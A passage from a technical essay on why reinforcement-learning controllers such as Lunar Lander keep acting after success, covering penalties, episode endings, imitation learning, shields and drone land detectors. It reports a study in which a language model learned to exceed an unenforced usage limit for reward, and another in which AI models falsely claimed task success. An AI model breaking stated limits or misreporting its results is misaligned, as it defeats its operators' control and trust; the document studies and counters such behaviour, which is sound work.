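TD3's score barely fell, while its roughness dropped by more than half. PPO and DDPG lost about 30 points, although scores varied widely between agents. Mysore and colleagues attribute the losses to slower arrivals. The average scores aren't enough to confirm this or to rule out that some landers failed to come to rest. Roughness is measured over the whole flight, so it doesn't isolate behavior on the pad.

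CAPS seems well suited to a lander that alternates between its left and right engines. It has no effect on a lander that holds one engine on, because an action that never changes has a smoothness penalty of zero. Removing that behavior requires a penalty on the size of the action. In the version with four discrete actions, a smoothness term is also hard to define, because there is no obvious distance between "fire left" and "do nothing".

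*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on CAPS but drops the term for similar states, on the grounds that the term for consecutive steps had much more influence. Mysore and colleagues had expected the dropped term to matter mainly when a policy moves from simulation to real hardware.

An engineer could apply the same trick to residual actions by adding a training term that raises the idle probability whenever a batch contains a landed state. The term acts on the policy itself, so the learner wouldn't have to discover a bonus. This looks promising for a lander whose idle probability is stuck at one half, but it is untested.

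### Scoring each action by its immediate effect

Yang's method, prescriptive policy learning, goes further and drops the reward altogether. The designer picks a few quantities that the actions affect directly, and for each state a reference value that they should move toward. For the lander, the quantities are the vertical, horizontal and angular velocities. Each action gets a score for how much closer it brings them:

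$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \tfrac12\left(\frac{\tilde q_i(s)-q_i(s)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{\tilde q_i(s)-q_i(s')}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is a velocity, $\tilde q_i$ is its reference, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale for deviations from that reference. The scale is 1 metre per second for vertical velocity, 0.5 metres per second for horizontal velocity and 0.3 radians per second for rotation, so deviations of these sizes count as equally serious. Training then raises the probability of actions with high scores, using δ in place of the return that an ordinary method would use.

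Once a leg touches the ground, each reference becomes an estimate of what the corresponding velocity will be on the next step with the engines off, so leaving the engines off gets the best score. For a standing lander the references are zero, and idling scores 0. An average side burst sets the lander moving at about 0.02 metres per second and scores −0.0008 for the horizontal motion alone. This difference is tiny, but it is present on every step and always favours idling, so the learner can find out that stopping is good without first idling for 25 steps in a row.

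The overall results are impressive:

| | Prescriptive policy learning | PPO on the standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success without wind | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Success with wind | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Training steps to 90% success, without wind | 19,700 | 520,000 |
| Training steps to 90% success, with wind | 29,300 | 790,000 |
| Median descent speed at first contact, without wind | 0.65 m/s | 0.98 m/s |

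Policies trained without wind also landed in 72.5% of windy episodes with no further training. A landing counts as a success only if the lander comes to rest, so almost none of the landers in still air can have kept firing their engines until time ran out.

It's much harder to tell whether the ground references helped, because Yang never trained a version without them. PPO came to rest almost as often with no such term, so comparing how often the landers came to rest could show little benefit, and Yang doesn't report how long they fired between contact and rest. PPO failed when Yang gave it these scores as a reward, but that run used different ground references as well as a different learning method, so it doesn't show whether the references helped.

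The ground references probably matter most when the lander comes down away from the pad. In flight, the reference for horizontal velocity grows with distance from the pad. If it still applied on the ground, a lander resting on a hillside would score better by pushing itself sideways. One way to test this would be to train two sets of landers, one with the ground references and one with the flight references throughout, and count the engine bursts after touchdown.

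### A penalty that left useful work intact

Engineers may worry that a penalty will keep a controller from acting when it should. The best recent evidence on this comes from a language model rather than a controller. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do office-style tasks with software tools. In one task, the model completes computing jobs and may call an external service up to a stated limit. The software doesn't enforce the limit, and exceeding it gets more work done and earns more reward.

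Shen compared training on the task reward alone with training that also subtracts 1 point from any attempt with a violation. The table shows results from 48 attempts in each condition. The limit is tight in the "restricted" condition, and the model is allowed to use more in the "authorized" condition.

| | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
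| Violations that beat every permitted strategy, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Useful work, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work, authorized | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty cut violations well below their starting level, and useful work still rose from its starting level. Most of the increase in work came where the model had permission to do more. Work barely improved under the tight limit, as expected, because much of the extra work in the middle column came from breaking the rule.

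Adding the penalty early in training helped. When Shen added it to a model that had already learned to break the limit, the penalty only partly reduced the violations.

Shen also works out that the penalty must exceed the best reward available with a violation minus the best available without one. For the lander that difference is negative, because stopping already earns about 81 points more than firing. Any penalty would be enough if the learner could find the best policy, so its size matters only for how easily the learner can detect that firing lowers its reward.

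Shen's once-per-attempt penalty would be a poor choice for the lander. Shen's starting model already obeyed the limit in about 73% of attempts, so training had plenty of good examples to reinforce. A lander that fires on half its steps will almost never land without a burst, and it would receive the same penalty for one burst as for 300. With a penalty for each burst, every burst it avoids would increase its reward.

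## Changing when training episodes end

A policy learns only from the states it visits during training, which depend on when episodes end. If episodes end at success, the policy isn't trained on what follows. Its actions after success are then a by-product of what it learned in other states, and they may go unnoticed until the real system keeps running past that point.

A policy that behaves well in some states can still behave badly in others. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) studies policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some policies trained to leave a stove off did so when they controlled the simulated robot from the start, but turned the stove on in every episode when they took over from the original policy partway through the task.

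### Four places to end a landing

| The episode ends | Main cost | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| At first contact | No practice on the ground | Engine firing, bounces and toppling |
| At rest | A bonus that takes 25 still steps to find | Firing that starts later |
| A fixed time after rest | Up to twice as much simulation | Firing that starts after the extra time |
| When the policy picks a "stop" action | Stops in mid-air during training | What the policy does if the engines stay live |

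Ending episodes at first contact keeps engine firing after landing from affecting the score, but doesn't remove it from the policy. Both contact flags are 0 in every state where the policy chooses an action. A network weight that multiplies an input of 0 has no effect on the output, so training gets no signal about how to adjust it. If the lander keeps running after contact, the flags switch to 1, and their effect on the output depends on the random starting weights.

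Some recent robot evaluations similarly don't measure whether success lasts. The evaluation in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) was meant to require that the goal hold for 300 steps, but the software interrupted the robot at the first step that met the goal, so the longer test decided none of the reported successes. The paper warns that its results don't show whether the agent can stop unaided. In *OpenRUA* (2026), an episode remains a success even if the robot later undoes its work.

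The standard rule ends an episode when the lander comes to rest. At rest, the lander gives the same readings as it did during the half-second of stillness before, so a policy without memory that always takes its most probable action will keep idling after the episode ends, unless sensor noise or a nudge changes the readings. A policy that samples its actions at random from its probabilities can still fire. One that idles on 98% of steps soon comes to rest, but it would fire about once a second if left running.

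Continuing for 200 steps (four seconds) after rest would expose that lander, which would fire about four times. This is about as long as a good landing takes, so it roughly doubles the simulation. The designer also has to decide when to pay the 100-point bonus:

- If the lander gets it only at the end of the extra time, it is worth about 10 points at touchdown instead of 78 (at γ = 0.99), and it is even harder to discover.
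- If the lander gets it every time it comes to rest, it can fire an engine to wake itself up and collect the bonus again.
- Paying it once, at the first rest, and then charging for each later burst avoids both problems.

Starting some episodes with the lander already on the pad is a cheaper way to provide the same practice.

An explicit stop action would end the episode and, on a real vehicle, cut power to the engines. Stopping could earn 100 points on the ground and lose 100 in the air. The learner could then find the bonus with one action instead of 25 in a row. But an untrained policy that picks evenly among five actions would stop after about five steps, long before it reached the ground. After enough of those penalties, it might learn never to stop. The simplest fix is to make the action unavailable until a leg touches down.

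### What to do when time runs out

If the episode continues for a fixed time after rest, every good landing ends at a time limit, so the learning algorithm has to handle time limits correctly. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for tasks that would carry on if nobody stopped them. The learner keeps an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the return from each state. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves the estimate for the previous state toward the target

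$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Treating a time limit as a termination drops the second term. Suppose a lander fires a side engine on every step of the 200-step extension, and each burst deducts 0.33 points (the standard 0.03 plus a penalty of 0.3). The true long-run deduction is 33 points. With the wrong target, the estimate settles at about 22, because one step in 200 appears to end the deductions for good.

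The opposite mistake is to treat an episode that ends because the lander came to rest as if it had reached a time limit. In the standard lander, the estimated value of standing still would then rise from about 80 points to about 400, as if the lander could collect the bonus twice a second forever.

Neither mistake explains the original habit. In the standard environment, mishandling the time limit raises the estimated value of firing a side engine forever only from −3 to about −2.6, which is still far below the value of stopping.

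Pardo and colleagues show that the rule can matter a lot in other tasks. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, they cut episodes off after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a termination always went to the nearest goal, while one with the correct target learned to head for the 50 points. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of 200 steps, and with the correct target it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

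Where a time limit is truly part of the task, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends adding the remaining time to the policy's input and counting no future reward after any ending, including a timeout. This would be a bad idea for a lander, which could learn to behave well only until the time limit. The paper's hopping robot, given the remaining time, learned to leap forward and fall just before time ran out, because falling no longer reduced its reward.

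### Charging for a timeout

Turchetta and colleagues used a lander that loses 100 points whenever time runs out. They cut off training episodes after 500 steps and test episodes after 2,000. The penalty helps the learner that needs it most very little, even though it seems to directly address the problem of a lander never coming to rest.

A learner that never comes to rest loses the 100 points however it behaves on the pad, so the penalty doesn't favour one action over another. This is almost true of a learner that idles on half its steps. If it touches down at step 200, its chance of coming to rest before step 500 is about 1 in 240,000. Idling on three quarters of its steps would raise the chance to about 5%. But at γ = 0.99, a 100-point penalty 300 steps later counts for only about 5 points at touchdown, so the change would reduce the expected penalty by only about a quarter of a point.

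The shorter limit makes matters worse. Under the usual 1,000-step limit, the chance at 75% idle is about 12%, even after a later touchdown.

The charge helps a learner more if it already stops fairly often. Raising idling from 75% to 90% increases the chance of resting in time from 5% to about 92%, which saves about 4 points with discounting and 87 without. The charge also discourages hovering, but it removes much of the reason to prefer hovering to crashing, since both now lose 100 points. Turchetta and colleagues could accept this because their method penalizes crashes separately.

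Their results don't show whether the penalty helped, because they trained no landers without it for comparison. Among landers trained in the original environment without their safety interventions, 0.9% to 2.4% of test episodes ran out of time, depending on the type of network and sensors. Yang's PPO landers had no such penalty, and they failed to come to rest in only 1.2% of episodes in still air.

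### When a learner imitates demonstrations

Imitation learning can give the learner a reason to avoid ending the episode, even if every demonstration ends with a perfect stop. In adversarial imitation, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the learner. A common reward for the learner is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. The learner gets nothing after the episode ends, so this reward encourages it to keep the episode going, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

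In the paper's example, the expert completes a two-step task directly. A learner that goes back once and repeats the first step earns about 37% more reward than one that copies the expert, even though the backward step itself earns none.

The same arithmetic applies to a landed craft. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the learner's idle steps from the expert's, so each one earns 0.69 points, and firing the engine earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, idling for 25 steps until the episode ends is worth about 15 points. Firing once every 25 steps keeps the episode going and is worth about 67 points.

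Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by adding an absorbing state, which the system enters when an episode terminates and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state too. If the last step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and each later step in the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the last step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

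In practice, they add a number to the state that is 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other readings are 0. If the expert's demonstrations also end there, the discriminator can learn to treat ending as expert behavior. In the lander example, if the absorbing state also earns 0.69 points a step, coming to rest is worth about 69 points, about 2 more than firing.

In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the learner failed completely without the correction, despite 600 human demonstrations, but quickly succeeded with it. In a hopping task, the discriminator was fixed at $D = 0.5$, so it carried no information about the expert. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score because it earned points just for staying upright.

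The correction has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra code around the environment. That code should add the absorbing state only after a true termination, because adding it at a time limit would train the discriminator as if the expert had chosen to end there.

### Robots that reach the goal and keep moving

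Several studies from 2026 measure whether robot policies stop after success. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 general-purpose AI models in simulated houses. Each model saw only camera images and had to end the task by reporting the result. The study scored the state of the house separately from the report, as a test for residual actions needs to do.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each left the house in the right state in roughly 40% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, while InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B never reported in 201 of the 399 episodes where it met the goal, and most of its actions after success were attempts to move around. Telling the models when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach helped several of them, but InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps as often as before.

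Some models had the opposite problem and claimed success before they had achieved it. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. For each of the ten models that the researchers examined most closely, at least 65% of false claims of success came before the model had made any progress on the task. A designer who only rewards stopping could therefore end up with a controller that stops too early instead of too late.

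*StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a robot policy that learned from demonstrations to find a named object in an unfamiliar home. The policy came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past. The paper traces this to the demonstrations, which average about 80 camera frames but contain only one stop each, so the policy gets little practice at recognizing when to stop.

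When the researchers gave the policy a correct description of the objects in view and the distance to the goal, its success rate rose to 89%. The policy could stop but wasn't detecting that it had arrived, so better perception should reduce the problem. With the correct distance supplied in both cases, the policy succeeded in 81.4% of episodes when GPT-6 Astra identified the objects and in 78.6% when the researchers' own small model did. The lander's failure has a different cause, since its contact flags already indicate its arrival.

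Physical robots also move when they have nothing to do. *Spa-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which the requested number of objects is already in place, and the policies moved anyway in 15–20% of trials. In two other tests, where no object matched the instruction, they moved in every trial. When they stayed still in the first test, it may therefore have had little to do with checking whether the task was done. *APT* (2026) reports that a robot arm occasionally grasps its target and then keeps pushing instead of placing it, but gives no count.

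### A stop action that has to pass a test

If a policy has a stop action, a designer can allow it only when sensor readings indicate that the task is over. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots without retraining the policy. The basic test requires the target to be visible and within 1.2 metres. If the policy proposes a stop that fails the test, the software looks for a replacement among the policy's 12 most probable actions.

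The test has several exceptions:

- For picking up and fetching objects, a visible target at an unknown distance passes.
- For finding an object, a proposed stop passes the initial check whenever the target is visible, at any distance.
- If no replacement is acceptable, the robot carries out the original stop anyway. When the task is to find an object, a replacement also has to reduce a measured physical risk, so a premature stop in a calm situation goes ahead.

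Across six combinations of task and policy, the full method cut the average safety cost (a score for events such as collisions) by 1.9% to 57.5%. Its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A simpler method that chose actions by probability and immediate risk had a lower safety cost in every case, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. It often ended episodes early because, after a collision, its risk formula penalizes every movement but exempts stopping from most of the penalty, so it rates stopping as safest even when the task is unfinished.

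The full method uses the same risk formula, so the test on stopping probably prevents many of these early endings. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure the test's effect separately.

The test does little about residual actions, because it mainly prevents premature stops. One version of the method does choose the stop action when its rules confirm that the task is complete, but only after a review has been triggered. A review is triggered by a repeated action that has just failed or caused a collision, a stop that fails the test, or a forbidden action. A robot that reaches its goal and keeps moving smoothly therefore doesn't trigger one.

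## Blocking actions from outside the controller

An engineer who can't change a policy, or can't wait for more training, can put a guard between the policy and the engines. The guard passes on each action the policy chooses unless the action breaks a stated condition, and then the guard sends a permitted action instead. Unlike a contact check inside the rules, a guard needs no access to the policy's internals, so it works on a neural network as easily as on a list of rules. Researchers call this kind of guard a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance.

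### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They build the shield as follows:

1. Write the specification as an automaton, a small machine that reads the observation and the action at each step and enters an error state if they break a condition. For the valve, the automaton counts the seconds since the last switch.
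2. Write a coarse model of the environment that covers everything the real system might do. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment picks each observation and the controller picks each action. The controller loses if it reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning states, from which the controller can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does.
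5. In each state, permit every action that is certain to lead to another winning state.
6. If the policy picks any other action, replace it with a permitted one.

Step 4 makes the shield act early. The tank's shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again.

For the lander, the specification is that both legs being down and the lander being nearly still for $k$ steps implies engines off. If $\ell_t$ means that both legs are down and the lander is nearly still at step $t$, the condition at every step is

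$$\ell_{t-k+1}\wedge\dots\wedge\ell_t \;\Rightarrow\; a_t=\text{idle}$$

The automaton for this is a counter. It goes up by one on each step that the lander stays still, stops at $k$, and returns to zero when the lander moves or a leg leaves the ground. While the counter is at $k$, the shield replaces every engine command with the idle action.

The rest of the shield is very easy to construct here. The specification always allows idling, so the controller can avoid the error by idling, and the shield needs no model of how the lander moves. Adding a condition such as "never tip over" would require a model, because the shield would have to predict the effect of each engine burst.

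### How many still steps to require

A small $k$ risks cutting the engines during a bounce. Suppose a lander touches down at 1 metre per second and rebounds at half that speed. Under the simulator's gravity of 10 metres per second squared, it is then off the ground for about five steps, which clears the contact flags and resets the counter. The risk is just before it leaves the ground, when the legs are down and the vertical speed passes through zero. If this reversal takes five steps and "nearly still" means below 0.25 metres per second, the lander counts as still for one or two of them. That could be long enough to trigger a guard with $k=1$, but not one with $k=10$.

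A large $k$ gives the policy more time to fire after a true landing, and the firing itself can stop the guard from ever acting. A lander that keeps firing one side engine gains about 0.02 metres per second with each step. If it passes the speed limit before the counter reaches $k$, the counter starts again. The last column below gives the value at touchdown of the 100-point bonus if the lander fires until the guard acts and then stops promptly.

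| $k$ | Wait before the guard acts | Speed one side engine can build up | Value of the bonus at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | almost none | 77 |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.2 m/s | 70 |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 61 |
| 100 | 2 s | 2 m/s | 28 |

Against a lander that holds one engine on, a guard with a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second works with $k=10$ but fails with $k=25$. A stricter speed limit makes the problem worse. At 0.01 metres per second, the limit Box2D uses for sleep, an average burst would reset the guard's counter just as it resets the sleep timer.

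These calculations assume a rigid block, so they are worth checking against logged landings. The engineer can find the longest run of still readings that ended in a bounce and set $k$ a few steps above it. If the guard also lets the engines fire again whenever the condition stops holding, a mistaken cut during a bounce ends as soon as a leg leaves the ground.

### Masking, shielding in training, and guarding only in use

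The simplest option is to add a guard after training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield placed after the policy works even if the policy is fixed. The drawback is that the policy was trained without the guard. In the drone experiments in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), such policies kept pushing against their limits and the filter kept correcting them, which made the controls jerky. The paper calls this chattering. A craft that has landed on the pad shouldn't chatter, because it stays still once its engines are off. But on a slope steeper than about 8 degrees, friction can't hold the craft, so it could slide, release the guard and fire again.

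Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula for discrete actions:

$$\pi_m(a\,|\,s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\sum_{a'\ \text{permitted}}\pi(a'\,|\,s)}$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. After $k$ still steps the lander has only one permitted action, so its masked probability is 1 whatever the network prefers. Training therefore gets no signal from those steps about the preference underneath. If someone later removes the mask, the old preference decides again.

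*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes masking much less work in simple grid worlds. Its software generates the model from the environment with one call, computes the shield once before training, and then trains a masked version of PPO.

In the third arrangement, the policy proposes actions during training and the guard replaces forbidden ones. The designer then has to decide what reward a replaced proposal gets. If it gets the reward for the action the engines carried out, firing and idling earn the same reward while the guard is active. The guard still helps the learner a little, because every landing now reaches the bonus. With $k=10$, a lander that idles from the start gets the bonus about ten steps earlier than one that fires until the guard acts, which is worth about 8 points. This advantage is far smaller than the 81 points by which stopping beats firing without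 a guard, but the learner can find it.

The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time a proposed action is replaced. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions in tests on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each.

For the lander, the guard also makes a penalty much safer. Without it, a penalty above 0.34 points a burst could make hovering better than landing for a lander that fires at every step. With the guard, the penalties stop when the lander comes to rest about 25 steps later, and the bonus follows. The same kind of calculation then puts the limit on the penalty at about 5 points a burst.

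Training through a filter does not have to lower the final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, provided the filter prevents every violation and blocks no more than necessary. However, the theorem covers only the policy and filter together, not the policy alone.

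### Whether policies come to depend on the guard

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, provide the main evidence. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each final policy 100 times with the guard on and off. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In docking, the guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft came closer, and success meant arriving within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second.

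The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO. An "explicit" guard uses a precomputed set of safe states, while an "implicit" one simulates a backup controller to see whether that controller could still keep the system safe.

| Task and guard | Penalty for interventions | Guard on | Guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, implicit | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, implicit | yes | 100% | 100% |
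| 2D docking, implicit | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, implicit | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, implicit | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, implicit | yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, explicit | no | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, explicit | yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, partly by chance, since agents trained identically except for the random seed can turn out differently. A penalty makes dependence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

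The number of actions the explicit guard blocks is a better measure of an agent's dependence on it than the success rate. Agents trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the guard off, but they broke the safety limits on about 155 of 230 steps. When the guard was on, it intervened on about 242 of 349 steps. Agents trained with a penalty needed about one intervention per flight, even though the penalty was only 0.001 points, compared with 1 point for docking. Blocked actions would also be the better measure for a lander, which can land well and still select an engine action at every step afterwards.

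PPO did particularly badly when the training data recorded the guard's action as if the agent had chosen it. Pendulum agents trained this way stayed up for all 200 steps with the guard but for only 65 on average without it. In 2D docking with the explicit guard, agents trained this way never succeeded. PPO learns from the probabilities of its own choices, so the training data should record the action that the policy proposed.

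Hamilton and colleagues did not settle how large the penalty should be. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, with five training runs per setting. Their penalty was a weight times the square of the correction's size. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
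| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

A weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter, but the resulting policy was almost useless without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered that return by about 3 points and removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter, though returns without the filter still varied widely. The higher weight looks worthwhile if the guard's sensor might fail. The filter is still needed, because every type of policy broke the safety limits without it.

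Training with the filter also helped on a real drone. Over five flights per setting, all with the filter on, policies trained without it had an average return of 264 out of a possible 375, compared with 316 for policies trained with it and a weight of 1.

Later methods mostly assume the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and in use, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) found that the return fell when the policy didn't train through the filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the override and its penalty led to larger deviations in the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, but the test can't separate their effects because they were removed together.

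These experiments concern speed limits, flight boundaries and similar constraints, not stopping after success, so their results apply to a landed craft only by analogy.

### Making the training account for blocked proposals

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) warn in *RECREG* that a policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn a high reward. This can happen if the shield is still learning and lets some of these actions through early on. They argue that treating the shield as part of the environment doesn't solve the problem, because the learner then credits the proposed action with the reward its replacement earned.

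RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. A shield permits an action only if the backup policy could still keep the risk of a violation below a set limit afterwards. When the shield rejects an action, the learner moves that action's value towards zero. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have.

That assumption may fail for a lander, whose rewards are often negative. In flight, a value of zero could make a forbidden action look better than every permitted one. On the pad the assumption should hold, since idling leads to the bonus and is worth up to 78 points. The method also needs a learner that estimates a value for each action, such as DQN. PPO doesn't estimate these values, so the closest equivalent is a penalty for proposing a blocked action.

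The researchers compared the version of RECREG that knows the environment's exact dynamics with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs them:

| Task | Return, RECREG | Return, ProbShield | Required safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | −21.4 | −26.0 | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 1.00 | 0.93 | 95% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 26.3 | 19.0 | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
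| Mini Pacman | 0.995 | 0.966 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more in all four tasks, and both methods met the safety requirement to within measurement error. The comparison doesn't show how much the zero-value rule contributed, because the two methods also choose permitted actions differently.

A version for larger problems played the submarine game Seaquest under a rule that, like the lander's, counts steps. The submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and expressing this rule took an automaton with 31 states. This version earned higher returns than the methods it was compared with and rarely broke the rule.

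Large shields are hard to inspect because they are usually tables listing the permitted actions for thousands of states. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain them with small decision trees on three levels. The first tree classifies the current state:

- safe, if every action has an acceptable risk
- critical, if only some actions do
- dangerous, if none does
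- unsafe, if a violation has already happened

A second tree explains which actions the shield permits in that kind of state, and a third shows how a forbidden action could lead to a violation. In one example, the shield stops a car from keeping its speed because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The third tree shows that if the car did keep its speed, even braking on the next step would be too late.

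Rieder and colleagues report trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. Smaller trees are easier to read, though their size doesn't guarantee that an operator will understand them. The lander's guard has little need for such a tree, since its whole state is one counter. Its "critical" states are those in which the counter has reached $k$, and it has no "dangerous" states because idling is always permitted.

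### Land detectors in drones

Ordinary drones already have a guard of this kind. Their autopilots include a land detector, which uses flight data to determine whether the drone is on the ground. When it detects a landing, the autopilot cuts the thrust and "disarms" the motors so that they can't spin.

The open-source autopilot PX4 does this in stages. An older copy of its developer guide, *Land Detector Configuration*, gives these conditions and timings for multicopters, some of which may have changed since:

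| State | When the detector reports it | What the position controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Ground contact | at the first signs of touching down | sets sideways thrust to zero |
| Maybe landed | after 0.25 s of contact with no rotation and low thrust | sets all thrust to zero |
| Landed | after a further 0.3 s | thrust stays at zero |

If the drone has data only on its thrust and rotation, the second stage must last 8 seconds instead of a quarter of a second before the detector can move to the third. According to the *land detector* section of PX4's current documentation, the drone disarms a set number of seconds after landing, and the user can switch this off. By default it disarms shortly after landing, according to PX4's *Land Mode (Multicopter)*.

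Cutting sideways thrust first deals with a common cause of residual action in position controllers. These controllers often add up past errors to correct a steady drift:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt$$

where $e$ is the distance from the target position, $u$ is the correction, and $K_p$ and $K_i$ are fixed gains. Suppose a drone lands half a metre from its target. In the air, the correction would tilt the drone and move it back until the error disappeared. On the ground it can't move freely, so the integral keeps growing and reaches 5 metre-seconds after ten seconds. The controller demands more and more thrust on one side, which can drag the drone or tip it over. Setting the output to zero prevents this, but the controller should also clear the stored sum, or the drone may lurch at its next take-off.

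ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, uses a similar test. According to a forum user's deliberately simplified account in *Pixhawk flying/landed state*, the software assumes that the drone has landed if the throttle is at its minimum and the vertical speed stays within 20 centimetres per second for long enough. The motors then idle until a delay runs out or the pilot disarms them. The two conditions work well together because a drone at minimum throttle would normally fall, so if it isn't falling, it is probably on the ground, though an updraught can occasionally hold it up.

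Both detectors use low thrust as evidence of landing, so a controller that keeps its throttle up on the ground can prevent them from detecting the landing. The guard then fails to block the behaviour it is meant to stop.

A forum report with a flight log from January 2026, *Drone Landed but landing was not detected and did not disarm*, describes a similar case. A drone touched down about a metre from its target marker, settled level, and stayed armed. When the pilot lowered the throttle and changed the flight mode, two motors sped up and a propeller tip hit the ground before the drone disarmed. An accumulated error could cause this surge, but the thread doesn't establish the cause. One reply suggested that the landing detector was working and the drone was waiting for a low-throttle command.

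The opposite mistake is to detect a landing in mid-air. PX4 classifies thrust as low based partly on a setting for the drone's hover throttle, which is 50% by default. A racing drone might hover at 35%, so with the default setting its normal thrust during a descent can look low enough for a landing. According to PX4, the drone then "twitches" as the motors switch off and immediately on again.

A drone that loses thrust for a tenth of a second drops about 5 centimetres, but a disarmed drone keeps falling, so it makes sense to cut thrust quickly and disarm only after a delay. A lander's guard could likewise block the engines after ten still steps but disable them permanently only after several seconds.

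### Guarding compared with retraining

A guard has two advantages over retraining. It works from the first landing after installation, and a tester can check its logic completely. With $k=10$, the counter has 11 values, and the tester only has to verify that it counts correctly and that the guard blocks every engine command when the count is 10. A check this complete is impractical for most neural networks.

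But the policy itself still outputs engine commands after landing. If it idled on half its steps before the guard was added, it will do so again once the guard is removed, for example by a software update or a transfer to another vehicle. A faulty sensor also disables the guard. In Lunar Lander, if a contact flag dropped out at the joint in the centre of the pad, the counter would stay at zero and the engines would keep firing.

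If false contact signals held both flags at 1 while the lander hovered, the guard would cut the engines after ten slow steps. After two steps of free fall, the lander would exceed 0.25 metres per second and the guard would let the engines fire again. The cycle could then repeat, much like the drone's twitching. If the cut-off were permanent, a lander 1 metre up would hit the ground at about 4.5 metres per second.

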